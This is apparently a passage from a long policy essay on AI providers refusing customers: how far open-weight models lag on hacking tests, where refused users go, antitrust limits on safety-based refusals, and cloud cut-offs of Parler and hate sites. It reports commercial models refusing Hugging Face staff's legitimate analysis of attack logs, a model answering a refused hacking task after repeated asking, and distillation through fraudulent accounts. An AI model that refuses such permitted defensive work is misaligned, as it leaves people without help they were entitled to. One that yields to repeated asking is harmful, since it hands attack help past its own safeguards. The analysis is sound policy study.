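Users who are refused could turn to open-weight models, but these are months behind the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared the two on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks that a model had to break into step by step. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best models of four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, it got as far as a model released almost seven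 months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The substitutes also cost less. At advertised prices, a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task but answered after being asked a few more times.

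Open-weight models may no longer be catching up in cyber capabilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on an index from the research group Epoch AI and placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened.

A lag measured in months hides large differences between tasks. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the leading open-weight model when it was released in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents a joint British and American test of K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 per cent, compared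 with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that K3 did not reach the final stage, where the attacker can run any code, on any of the 41 flaws. The best comparison models reached it on an average of 20. Refusing to help with that last step would have denied substantial help to an attacker whose only alternative was K3, while refusing to explain a known flaw would have denied much less.

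K3 is also hard to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips, so a gang without that much hardware would have to rent it or pay a company that hosts the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes removing models from download sites as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, although copies remain in circulation.

Other hosted models can catch up faster than open-weight ones. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that a second developer's model matched Mythos Preview on expert hacking tasks by 30 April 2026, within weeks of Project Glasswing's launch, scoring 71.4 per cent against Mythos Preview's 68.6. Attackers can use such a rival as a substitute only if its developer answers requests that Anthropic refuses. Its arrival need not help them much if both companies refuse the same requests, but it would matter a great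 deal if an open-access mandate applied to only one of them.

Evidence about biology is more limited. In a separate assessment, NIST found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. The result shows that GLM-5.2 answers more of these questions, but not how useful the answers would be to someone making a weapon. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its hacking tests.

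### Where refused users go

The share of refused users who move to a substitute (70 per cent in the invented example) is much harder to measure than the quality of the substitutes. A provider can see that an account is no longer active, but not whether the owner gave up or downloaded something else. Commey's list of quantities nobody has measured includes the time attackers and defenders need to find a substitute.

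Some excluded users return under false identities. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This shows how persistent a well-funded organisation can be, but it is probably weak evidence of how persistent an angry teenager who wants to knock a school's website offline would be. The disclosure also covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, so it can't be used to determine how many it missed.

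Criminologists have studied for decades whether preventing crime in one place or form shifts it to another, which they call displacement. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, for instance with better locks or lighting. They found signs of displacement in 26 per cent of their observations and the opposite in 27 per cent, with crime also falling in places or ways the project had not targeted. Displacement is probably more common among AI users, at least for requests that many models can answer, because someone refused by ChatGPT can ask another model within a minute, whereas a burglar has to find another suitable house.

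Determined organisations may respond to a restriction by building their own substitute. Stout describes a study by Ernest Liu and colleagues of the 2007 US export controls on China. Imports of the controlled goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. A company shut out of Claude could respond similarly, but an individual fraudster could not.

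An attacker's ability to substitute another model also depends on skill. Attackers can make up for some of a weaker model's shortcomings with a scaffold, a program that breaks the work into steps and checks the results. In the experiments in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a setup with an expert-built scaffold found all nine of the flaws it was looking for, while a model working alone found none. The paper considers the argument that refusals still hold back ordinary attackers, who can't build such a scaffold, but replies that the groups policymakers fear most have the necessary skill and that anyone can use a scaffold once someone publishes it.

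Honest users also switch models when they are refused. In July 2026, during a test with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Commey, Hugging Face's staff first asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

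This episode supports both sides of the argument. The safeguards obstructed the victims during the attack, and nobody has published how much this delayed them. But the substitute was good enough, and it kept sensitive records inside the company. Hugging Face recommended that organisations keep an approved model of their own in reserve, and did not ask providers to drop their safeguards. A small hospital with no AI staff would have found it much harder to maintain its own model.

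### Buying time, losing sight and building resilience

Supporters of refusals now mostly accept that a dangerous capability will spread, but argue that refusing buys time to fix the most important weaknesses first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, rejects the comparison with a good man who has the same gun as a bad man. He argues that if attackers and defenders start with the same model, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching, so defenders need to get a better model first. Landolt and colleagues' result supports this, and the measured lag of four to seven months suggests that refusals can buy some time.

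It is less clear whether defenders use the time well. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes flaws found with AI to the organisations that can fix them. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone was fixing them. Landolt and colleagues use an estimate that software companies take about 63 days on average to repair a known flaw, which would take up about half of a four-month lead.

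The opposing view is that refusals drive users to models that no provider monitors. A gang using a hosted model leaves payment details and a record of every request with the provider, which it can avoid by running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. Stout argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to spot abuse and can do so long before a regulator could. He wants policymakers to strengthen that monitoring instead of restricting open-weight models, which he thinks defenders need to protect billions of devices cheaply.

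Answering dangerous requests in order to keep monitoring the customer would be a risky policy, and Stout doesn't propose it. Monitoring can let a provider close an account before its owner finishes a project that takes weeks, such as breaking into a network, but it is almost useless when a single answer does the damage. A provider can also refuse a request and still keep the record or report it to the police, so one refusal doesn't stop it from monitoring the customer. A ban is more likely to, which is another reason to restrict a use before excluding a person.

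A third group thinks the argument over access distracts from the need for resilience, the ability to withstand attacks whoever carries them out. After tests in December 2026 showed how far the best models had advanced, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the risk had changed for all organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the centre advised them to take unnecessary systems off the internet, fix flaws within hours instead of days, and keep tested backups, though it admitted that none of this advice was new.

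Resilience works against attackers using hosted models, open-weight models or no AI at all, so the case for it doesn't depend on how many refused users go elsewhere. But building it takes time and labor. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes what people called "Black October", when companies disclosed a rush of critical flaws and emergency security teams struggled to keep up. Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working, and expected the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous capabilities, replies that hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as ransomware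 crews can.

These positions fit together better than their supporters sometimes suggest. Refusals give defenders time, resilience is what they should do with it, and monitoring catches some of the people who stay. The real disagreement is about how long the time is and who loses access while it lasts. (Critics also object that a few companies end up deciding who counts as a defender.)

### When a duty to serve would matter most

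A duty to serve would add the most harm when one provider is far ahead of the rest, as happened in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports on a test in which AISI asked three OpenAI models to take over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

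The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, an attacker who could not get this capability from OpenAI would have had trouble finding an equivalent. If the substitute in the invented example were only 5 per cent as effective, the 70 people who moved to it would do 3.5 units of harm. Refusing would avoid 76.5 units of harm compared with serving and monitoring, and a strict duty to serve would bring nearly all of it back.

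Honest customers also lose most from a refusal when no other provider offers a good substitute. A security firm can do without Claude's help in explaining a known flaw, because GLM-5.2 will explain it. It can't replace a model that breaks into hardened networks unaided, and a competitor with access to one will win its clients. So customers have the best reason to demand a duty to serve for the same capabilities that would make such a duty most dangerous. Vetting through a trusted-access programme makes the most sense for these capabilities, because it matters most here whether the provider admits a hospital's tester or a gang.

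A duty to serve would add the least misuse where several open-weight models already do the job almost as well and the provider can monitor what customers do. For example, a provider that refused to review source code for common mistakes would inconvenience its customers without stopping many attackers, and a court could reasonably ask it to serve those customers.

The value of refusing depends on the scale of the possible harm as well as on how many people switch to another provider. If a request could help someone start a pandemic, stopping a few percent of the people who would misuse the answer might be worth refusing thousands of students. Opportunists without expertise have the fewest alternatives, and novices need a great deal of help in biology, so refusals may matter more there than the lag on hacking tests suggests.

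Open-weight models soon gain capabilities that only closed models had. If they remain six or seven months behind, one of them will be able to do what the Astra models did to Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027, though AISI cautions that its past measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps. A law that listed the capabilities providers could refuse would need revising at least every six or seven months. Otherwise, it would keep letting providers refuse honest customers tools that any attacker could download.

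## When a safety reason defends shutting out a competitor

Some customers that AI providers refuse on safety grounds also compete with them. The three-person security firm would be a competitor if the provider sold its own security scanner. No American law obliges the provider to serve the firm, so the firm would have to argue that the refusal breaks antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses. The main federal antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 forbids a single firm from winning or keeping a monopoly by improperly excluding rivals.

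A defendant can reply under either section that it acted for safety. Telephone companies and phone makers have both tried this, with mixed success.

### When one firm must deal with a rival

Antitrust law, unlike carrier law, generally leaves a business free to choose its customers. The Supreme Court made its broadest exception in *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973). Otter Tail sold electricity in hundreds of towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of the towns decided to run their own local systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power from other suppliers over its lines. The Court held that Otter Tail had illegally protected its monopoly. It noted that no engineering problem had prevented the company from serving the towns, which suggests that such a problem might have excused the refusal.

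In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, and Highlands owned the fourth. Aspen Skiing ended a joint ticket that the two companies had long sold. It then refused to sell Highlands any lift tickets, even at full price, and turned away skiers carrying bank-guaranteed Highlands vouchers. Aspen Skiing said it could not track how many skiers used each mountain, and that Highlands' poorer service might damage Aspen Skiing's reputation. The jury disbelieved these reasons. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict because Aspen Skiing seemed willing to lose sales and goodwill to hurt a smaller rival.

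The Court retreated in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004). A customer of AT&T complained that Verizon, which owned the local telephone network, had been slow to connect its rivals' customers. A statute required Verizon to share the network, but the Court would not treat a breach as an antitrust violation. Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Trinko Decision* explains that, in Justice Scalia's opinion, even a monopolist has no general duty to deal with its rivals. Scalia placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2 liability. Creighton and Jacobson (2012) note that *Aspen Skiing* had been bedrock law in 1986.

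The Court worried that forced sharing would discourage companies from building valuable things, and that judges would be bad at setting the terms. It also pointed out that a regulator was already policing Verizon, which is not true of AI providers. A rival cut off by an AI provider might also have a stronger case because hosted-model providers sell access to the public. Otter Tail and the Aspen company refused rivals something they already sold to other people, whereas Verizon had never put the disputed parts of its network on the market.

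The federal appeals court that covers California has nevertheless made such claims very hard to win. Under its 2020 ruling in *FTC v. Qualcomm*, a company must deal with a rival only if it has ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, sells the same product to similar customers, and could have had no purpose in ending the arrangement except to give up short-term gains for later profits from excluding competition. A plausible safety reason might defeat a claim under that last condition before anyone checked whether it was the real reason.

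### How a court would test the reason

A federal appeals court set out the usual order of proof in its 2001 ruling against Microsoft, and courts follow a similar order under Section 1. Suppose only one provider's model can write reliable attack code. The provider also sells a scanner, and it refuses to give the three-person firm access to the model because the firm wants to build a better scanner.

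The firm must first prove that the provider has monopoly power. Courts rarely find that a company with less than half of a market has it, and in late 2026 several companies sell strong models, so most real claims would probably fail at this step. The firm must then show harm to competition, meaning that scanner buyers pay more or get worse products. Its own losses are not enough. If 20 other scanner makers still had access to the model, the firm would struggle to show that buyers were harmed.

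If the firm succeeds, the provider must justify the refusal. In a 1992 case about Kodak, the Supreme Court said that the right to refuse a competitor "exists only if there are legitimate competitive reasons for the refusal". The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, warns that the Court's view of these cases changed radically with *Trinko*, but a provider whose refusal has harmed competition still needs a reason. It might show that criminals posing as testers had used its model, and that hospitals would not buy from a company that supplied their attackers. That reason concerns the quality of what the provider sells, so a court could accept it.

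The firm can then try to prove that the reason is a pretext, perhaps by showing that the provider gave attack code to equally unknown firms that had no plans for a scanner. Or it can concede that the reason is real and show that a less restrictive alternative, such as checking the hospital's contract, would keep criminals out just as well. If neither argument succeeds, the court may weigh the harm to competition against the benefit, though judges seldom reach that step.

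California prosecutors will have an easier route when the state's COMPETE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act applies to single firms with "substantial market power", a term it does not define. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Redefines "Monopolization"* (2026), the prosecutor first shows an anticompetitive purpose or immediate effect. The company then offers a justification that benefits competition, but the prosecutor can still win by proving that less restrictive means would have achieved the same benefit. The law firm expects enforcers to look at restrictions on access to software interfaces, through which most companies reach hosted models. Only the attorney general and district attorneys can sue, so the security firm would have to persuade one of them to take up its case.

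### Security claims that courts and regulators have tested

The earliest American tests of this defense came under communications law. AT&T forbade customers to attach anything it had not supplied to its telephones. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not overhear. AT&T said the device harmed telephone service, and the Federal Communications Commission agreed because the cup made voices fainter and less clear. In 1956 a federal appeals court overturned that decision. A caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and the court held that customers could use their telephones in ways that helped them without harming the public.

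The Carterfone connected two-way radios to the telephone network, which was useful to people on remote oil fields. AT&T argued that it needed complete control over equipment to protect the network. In 1968 the Commission asked for evidence of actual harm, found none, and struck down the ban. It left telephone companies free to propose standards that would keep out harmful equipment.

AT&T then allowed customers to connect their own equipment only through a protective device that it supplied. The Commission eventually replaced this requirement with a certification programme that let anyone connect equipment that met published technical standards. The manufacturer Litton sued under antitrust law, and a jury found that AT&T had acted in bad faith over the protective device. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 1983, with damages of more than $270 million after tripling. The network did need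 protection from faulty equipment, but certification provided it without giving AT&T control over its competitors' sales.

Apple had more success in *Epic Games v. Apple*. Epic, which makes the game Fortnite, challenged Apple's rule that iPhone users could get apps only through its App Store. Apple said that its staff's review of each app kept out fraud and malware, and that buyers chose iPhones partly for this reason. Epic's chief executive testified that this was part of why he chose an iPhone. In 2023 the appeals court accepted the justification because better security helped Apple compete with Android phones. Epic proposed that Apple adopt the looser system it uses for Mac computers, where software scans each program, and add some human review. But Epic had to prove that this would be virtually as effective without costing much more, and the court held that it had not.

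The trial judge had separately ordered Apple to let developers tell users about other ways to pay. Apple responded by charging a commission of up to 27 per cent on those purchases and showing users a full-screen warning before they left the app. In 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt. Internal messages showed that employees had chosen words for the warning because they sounded scary. Apple had won on one security claim and lost credibility on another, mostly because the evidence differed.

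The US government's own case against Apple, filed in 2024, concerns restrictions on products such as digital wallets, smartwatches and messaging apps. The Justice Department calls Apple's privacy and security reasons an "elastic shield" that stretches to suit its business. It alleges, for example, that Apple left text messages between iPhones and Android phones less secure than it could have made them. The Network Law Review reports that a federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case in June 2025. At that stage the judge only had to decide whether the allegations were plausible, so Apple did not have to prove its security reasons.

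European law requires more of a large company. In 2018 Google refused to let the energy company Enel X run its app for finding electric-car chargers on Android Auto, the system that shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google cited security and the work needed to create a template for this new kind of app. Italy's competition authority fined it more than €100 million. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a refusal could be illegal even if Enel X could survive without Android Auto, because Google had built the system for outside developers to use. Google could justify its refusal by showing that a template was technically impossible or would endanger the system's security. Otherwise it had to develop one within a reasonable time, and could charge a fair price for it. The court left it to the Italian judges to apply this test.

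The Digital Markets Act contains a similar test. Gatekeepers must admit other companies' apps and app stores, and must let competing devices and services work with their operating systems and virtual assistants. Any security measures they take must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", and they must justify them. In March 2025 the Commission used the Act to specify how Apple had to open nine iPhone features to other makers' devices, despite Apple's objections about privacy and security. Apple challenged the decision in court.

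*Epic* and the European rules differ most in who has to prove whether a narrower safeguard would work. Epic had to design an alternative to Apple's system without Apple's knowledge of its own security, whereas a European gatekeeper has to show that it needs the restriction it chose. If the Commission classified an AI service as a virtual assistant and designated its provider, a rival could ask to connect to it and the provider would have to prove the danger. Putting the burden on the provider seems the better rule for ordinary software, though for attack code or pathogen design a public body could reasonably accept less evidence, as carrier law does when the possible harm is great.

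### Anthropic's cut-offs of Windsurf and OpenAI

The best-known refusals by an AI company have involved very little safety reasoning. Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, citing a shortage of capacity and the startup's expected sale to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Jared Kaplan confirmed the sale was the main reason. The shortage may have been real, but it does not explain why Anthropic restricted Windsurf and not others. According to The American Bazaar, the rival coding tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 on launch day. The sale to OpenAI fell through, and Windsurf regained its access after Cognition, the maker of Devin, bought it in July.

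Windsurf would probably have lost an antitrust case anyway. Other companies sold capable coding models, and its users could still connect to one of the new Claude models through their own Anthropic accounts. Companies without monopoly power may also lawfully refuse to supply another because it competes with them. Anthropic could be candid because its true reason was legal. A provider that dominated its market would have more to lose by giving such a reason, so it would be more tempted to cite safety instead.

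Two months later Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access, this time citing breach of contract. Its terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer its models or use them to develop competing products. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. OpenAI gave safety as a reason to keep its access. Its spokeswoman called testing other companies' systems "industry standard" for measuring progress and improving safety, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

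That exception is a small example of a less restrictive alternative. It kept the use with the clearest public benefit and ended the one that helped a competitor build products. It also let Anthropic decide which tests counted as safety evaluations, a decision a rival would have trouble challenging.

There are both commercial and safety reasons to ban using a model's answers to train competing models. The commercial reason is that a rival should not get cheaply what the provider spent billions to develop, and courts accept preventing such free-riding as a legitimate aim. The safety reason is that a rival might copy the model's abilities without its refusals. This is a strong reason to stop anyone collecting thousands of answers about hacking or pathogens. It does not justify stopping a company from using Claude's answers to train a model that sorts invoices, though a ban on all competing development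 can cover that too. For a provider without a monopoly, the commercial reason would be enough, and a court would never need to consider safety.

A dominant provider would be in a weaker position if it attached such a condition to every sale. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), a newspaper refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a local radio station. Since then, courts have scrutinized sellers more closely when they use their customers' dependence against a rival than when they simply refuse to sell.

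### When several companies adopt the same safety rule

When several providers share a safety rule, refused attackers have fewer places to go, but so do honest customers who are refused. This is one reason the law treats agreements between competitors much more strictly than one firm's refusal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act also doesn't require a monopoly, and judges can stop an agreement without having to set the terms of a forced sale.

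The Supreme Court limited the safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers into cheap and dangerous designs. The Court refused to consider whether buildings would be safer without price competition, since Congress had decided in favour of competition. It said an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

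*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) extended the point to information. Dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said insurers relying on X-rays alone would refuse care that patients needed. The Court replied that the dentists could not decide for insurers what information was good for them. It also noted that the evidence did not show harm to patients.

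These rulings leave room for safety rules that make a product more reliable or easier to trust, but not for the argument that people are better off with less competition. Companies can also misuse a legitimate safety standard to shut out a competitor. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company complained that a gas industry association had denied its burner a seal of approval after arbitrary tests that its competitors influenced, and that gas companies then refused to supply homes that used it. The Court allowed the lawsuit. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes. The Court denied them immunity from antitrust law, even though they said plastic was a fire hazard. They could have made that argument to the association without recruiting voters.

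AI companies face a case of this kind. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for leading companies to slow down together so that safety research could catch up. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to those that don't. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the essay's first step as placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Amodei wrote that the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies didn't need to wait for a waiver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

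Six days after the essay, four subscribers sued the companies in *Buist v. Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they rely on public statements and press reports, without any internal documents. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They object to competitors agreeing on the pace of AI development at all, and do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. The Indian Express's *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'* contrasts four carmakers that each decide separately to add a safety feature before launching their next model with four that agree not to make faster cars.

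If the companies did agree to slow down, *Professional Engineers* would make it hard for them to defend the agreement by arguing that slower progress is safer. But the subscribers have to prove an agreement, and executives who praise an essay on the same day may not have promised each other anything. The subscribers also have to show what they lost. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent ruling by a federal judge in California against consumers who said that Google's contracts had held back innovation in search but had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in late October the parties in *Buist* were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could leave the case for private arbitration.

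Federal officials doubt that the companies need an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A 2014 policy from two agencies already allows companies to share technical information about cyberattacks, and the article suggests it could serve as a template for sharing model vulnerabilities and incident reports. Release dates and the speed of development are much closer to what companies compete on than that kind of information is.

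A similar line probably applies to banned customers. Anthropic could warn OpenAI that a group was using fake accounts to develop malware, and let OpenAI decide whether to ban it. If the two agreed that a ban by one meant a ban by both, they would be jointly refusing to deal with that customer.

The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They began asking for views on new ones in February 2026 but still had not issued any months later, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In the meantime, companies can ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge a plan. A favorable letter would reassure companies about a government challenge but would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing.

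In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts opposed an exemption, and many of those wanted agency guidance. One argued that *Professional Engineers* may prevent the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all. Another pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. These objections are persuasive against letting companies privately agree on speed. They are weaker against a public rule that orders every company to slow down, because the companies would then be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

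Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected companies, is harder to classify. Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that it could be an illegal joint refusal to deal. Google, for example, could fix its browser while smaller browser makers waited for access. Singh also notes that OpenAI held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, but that the large-scale harms it feared did not occur.

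Whether Singh is right depends largely on who chose the members. If Anthropic alone chose them, the exclusion looks like one firm's refusal, even though the members share information. If the members had a say in keeping competitors out, it would be much closer to the gas companies' refusal to supply the unapproved burner. Anthropic's later decisions to admit more organisations and publish criteria weaken a claim of lasting exclusion. Singh recommends a business review letter that would limit how long the exclusivity lasts and stop members from using the model to improve their commercial products. The Justice Department quickly issued business review letters for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic.

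### Signs of a pretext

The weakest safety reasons usually lack any record of harm. AT&T, for example, could not show that the Carterfone had damaged the telephone network. An AI provider that refuses a customer should be able to describe the misuse it fears and how that customer could cause it. A new capability may have no record of misuse, but the provider can still produce the results of its own tests.

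A safety concern also deserves suspicion if it first appears after the customer launches a competing product or after a lawsuit begins. So does a restriction that ends when the customer changes owner, as Windsurf's did, unless the new owner is safer in a way that relates to the stated risk.

A provider that applies the rule to rivals while exempting its own products or partners may be using safety as a pretext. But there might be a safety reason for the difference, such as the provider's own scanner hiding the raw attack code from users. The fair comparison is therefore with a rival that offers to hide the code too. If the provider still refuses that rival, it has to explain why the same safeguard works only in its own product.

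The safety reason may also be a pretext if the provider refuses more access than the danger requires, or rejects a narrower safeguard without testing it, especially one it already accepts from customers who don't compete with it.

Internal messages are often the best evidence, as in Apple's case, but outsiders rarely see them without a lawsuit or an official investigation. Morrison Foerster advises companies with significant market positions to record their reasons for important restrictions and why less restrictive ones would not work. Such records do not prove that the reasons are genuine, because a dishonest company with a good lawyer would keep them too. A court should therefore check whether the company wrote them before or after it knew which competitor it would shut out.

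## Cut-offs by cloud, hosting and network companies

A company that rents out servers can shut down a service for all its users by closing one account. It also knows less about the conduct it is punishing, because it normally doesn't see the posts on a social network or the answers from a chatbot running on its servers. It has to rely on complaints, press reports and its own billing records.

In January 2021 the social network Parler claimed 15 million accounts and admitted to a backlog of 26,000 posts that might encourage violence. Even if each post had come from a different account, those accounts would have been fewer than two in every thousand, though the backlog probably missed some violent posts. When Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, suspended Parler, all 15 million accounts lost access.

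### Amazon and Parler

Parler described itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and preferred to remove as little content as possible. It had rented servers from AWS since 2018. AWS said it had repeatedly warned Parler about violent posts in the weeks before Trump supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Apple and Google dropped Parler from their app stores after the riot. On 9 January AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend Parler's account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. AWS wrote that Parler had no effective process for complying with its terms and posed "a very real risk to public safety".

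Parler sued on the morning of 11 January and asked for an order restoring the service. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused ten days later in the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler had argued that AWS was illegally helping Twitter and that AWS's safety reason was a pretext, since Twitter carried similar posts. Rothstein found no evidence that AWS and Twitter had acted together against Parler. AWS had signed a contract in December to host Twitter's main feed but had not yet started, so it had no Twitter posts to take down.

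Parler also argued that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach, but the next clause let AWS suspend or end the service immediately. Parler did not deny that some posts broke the rules. Rothstein accepted that the shutdown might do Parler irreparable harm, but Parler had conceded that money could make up for much of it. She rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content.

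The court ruled before either side had to hand over internal documents, and Parler had not argued that AWS was a common carrier. If AWS had owed a duty to serve, the contract would not have settled the matter, and AWS would have had to show that the cut-off was reasonable. It could have pointed to specific posts, earlier warnings and a recent riot. Sitaraman thinks AWS acted because of violence and sees no sign that politics or competition was the issue. Parler's best reply would have been that one day's notice gave it no time to finish the moderation system it said it was building. Parler dropped the federal case in March 2021 and sued again in state court.

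On the day of the ruling, Parler had only a bare-bones page run through a Russian-owned service, according to *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021). Parler returned on 15 February, five weeks after the shutdown, apparently with help from SkySilk, a Los Angeles cloud company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that hackers on Twitter had identified SkySilk as the host, and that the founder of a hacking group had confirmed it from public records.

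### Cloudflare and three hated websites

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors. It speeds up pages and absorbs denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic until it fails. The sites in these three cases kept their content on other companies' servers, so Cloudflare could not delete it, but withdrawing its service exposed the sites to attackers.

Cloudflare's first well-known cut-off was of the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, on 16 August 2017. GoDaddy and Google had already refused to serve the site that week. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the tipping point was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly shared its ideology. Cloudflare's terms let it drop anyone at its sole discretion, and it gave no warning. Fox Business' *Cloudflare Axes Daily Stormer, But Acknowledges Slippery Slope*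 quotes Prince telling his staff that he had woken up "in a bad mood" and that "No one should have that power." The site was soon back online with a competitor that advertised that it did not respond to legal process.

Cloudflare dropped the forum 8chan on 5 August 2019, two days after a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas. The suspect appeared to have posted a statement on 8chan just before the attack, as had the suspected gunman in an earlier synagogue shooting. Cloudflare announced in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* (2019) that service would end at midnight. It conceded that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law, but called it lawless by design. Albanesius reported that an 8chan administrator announced the same day that the forum was moving to BitMitigate, which had recently begun protecting the Daily Stormer.

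BitMitigate's owner, Epik, rented its servers from Voxility. AzVision's *Why banning hate sites is so hard* describes how Voxility then stopped renting to Epik. Voxility cut off all of Epik to remove one of Epik's customers, 8chan, and the Daily Stormer went offline too. 8chan did not return until November, under the name 8kun.

By 2022 Cloudflare had decided that both cut-offs were wrong. On 31 August Prince and Starzak wrote in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that the company should not have the power to end a site's protection against cyberattacks because of what the site publishes. Three days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users stalked and harassed people. Clara Sorrenti, a transgender video streamer, had been leading a campaign to have the site dropped. In *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022), Cloudflare denied acting because of the campaign. It said that threats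 on the site had escalated over 48 hours into an "immediate threat to human life", and that it had alerted the police but they were responding too slowly to keep up with the danger.

The operator of Kiwi Farms said he had received only a vague suspension notice, according to Initial Charge's *Cloudflare Blocks Kiwi Farms* (2022). The blog's author wondered whether Cloudflare would restore service if the forum removed illegal content and cooperated with the police, which Cloudflare's announcement did not address.

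### Microsoft and Unit 8200

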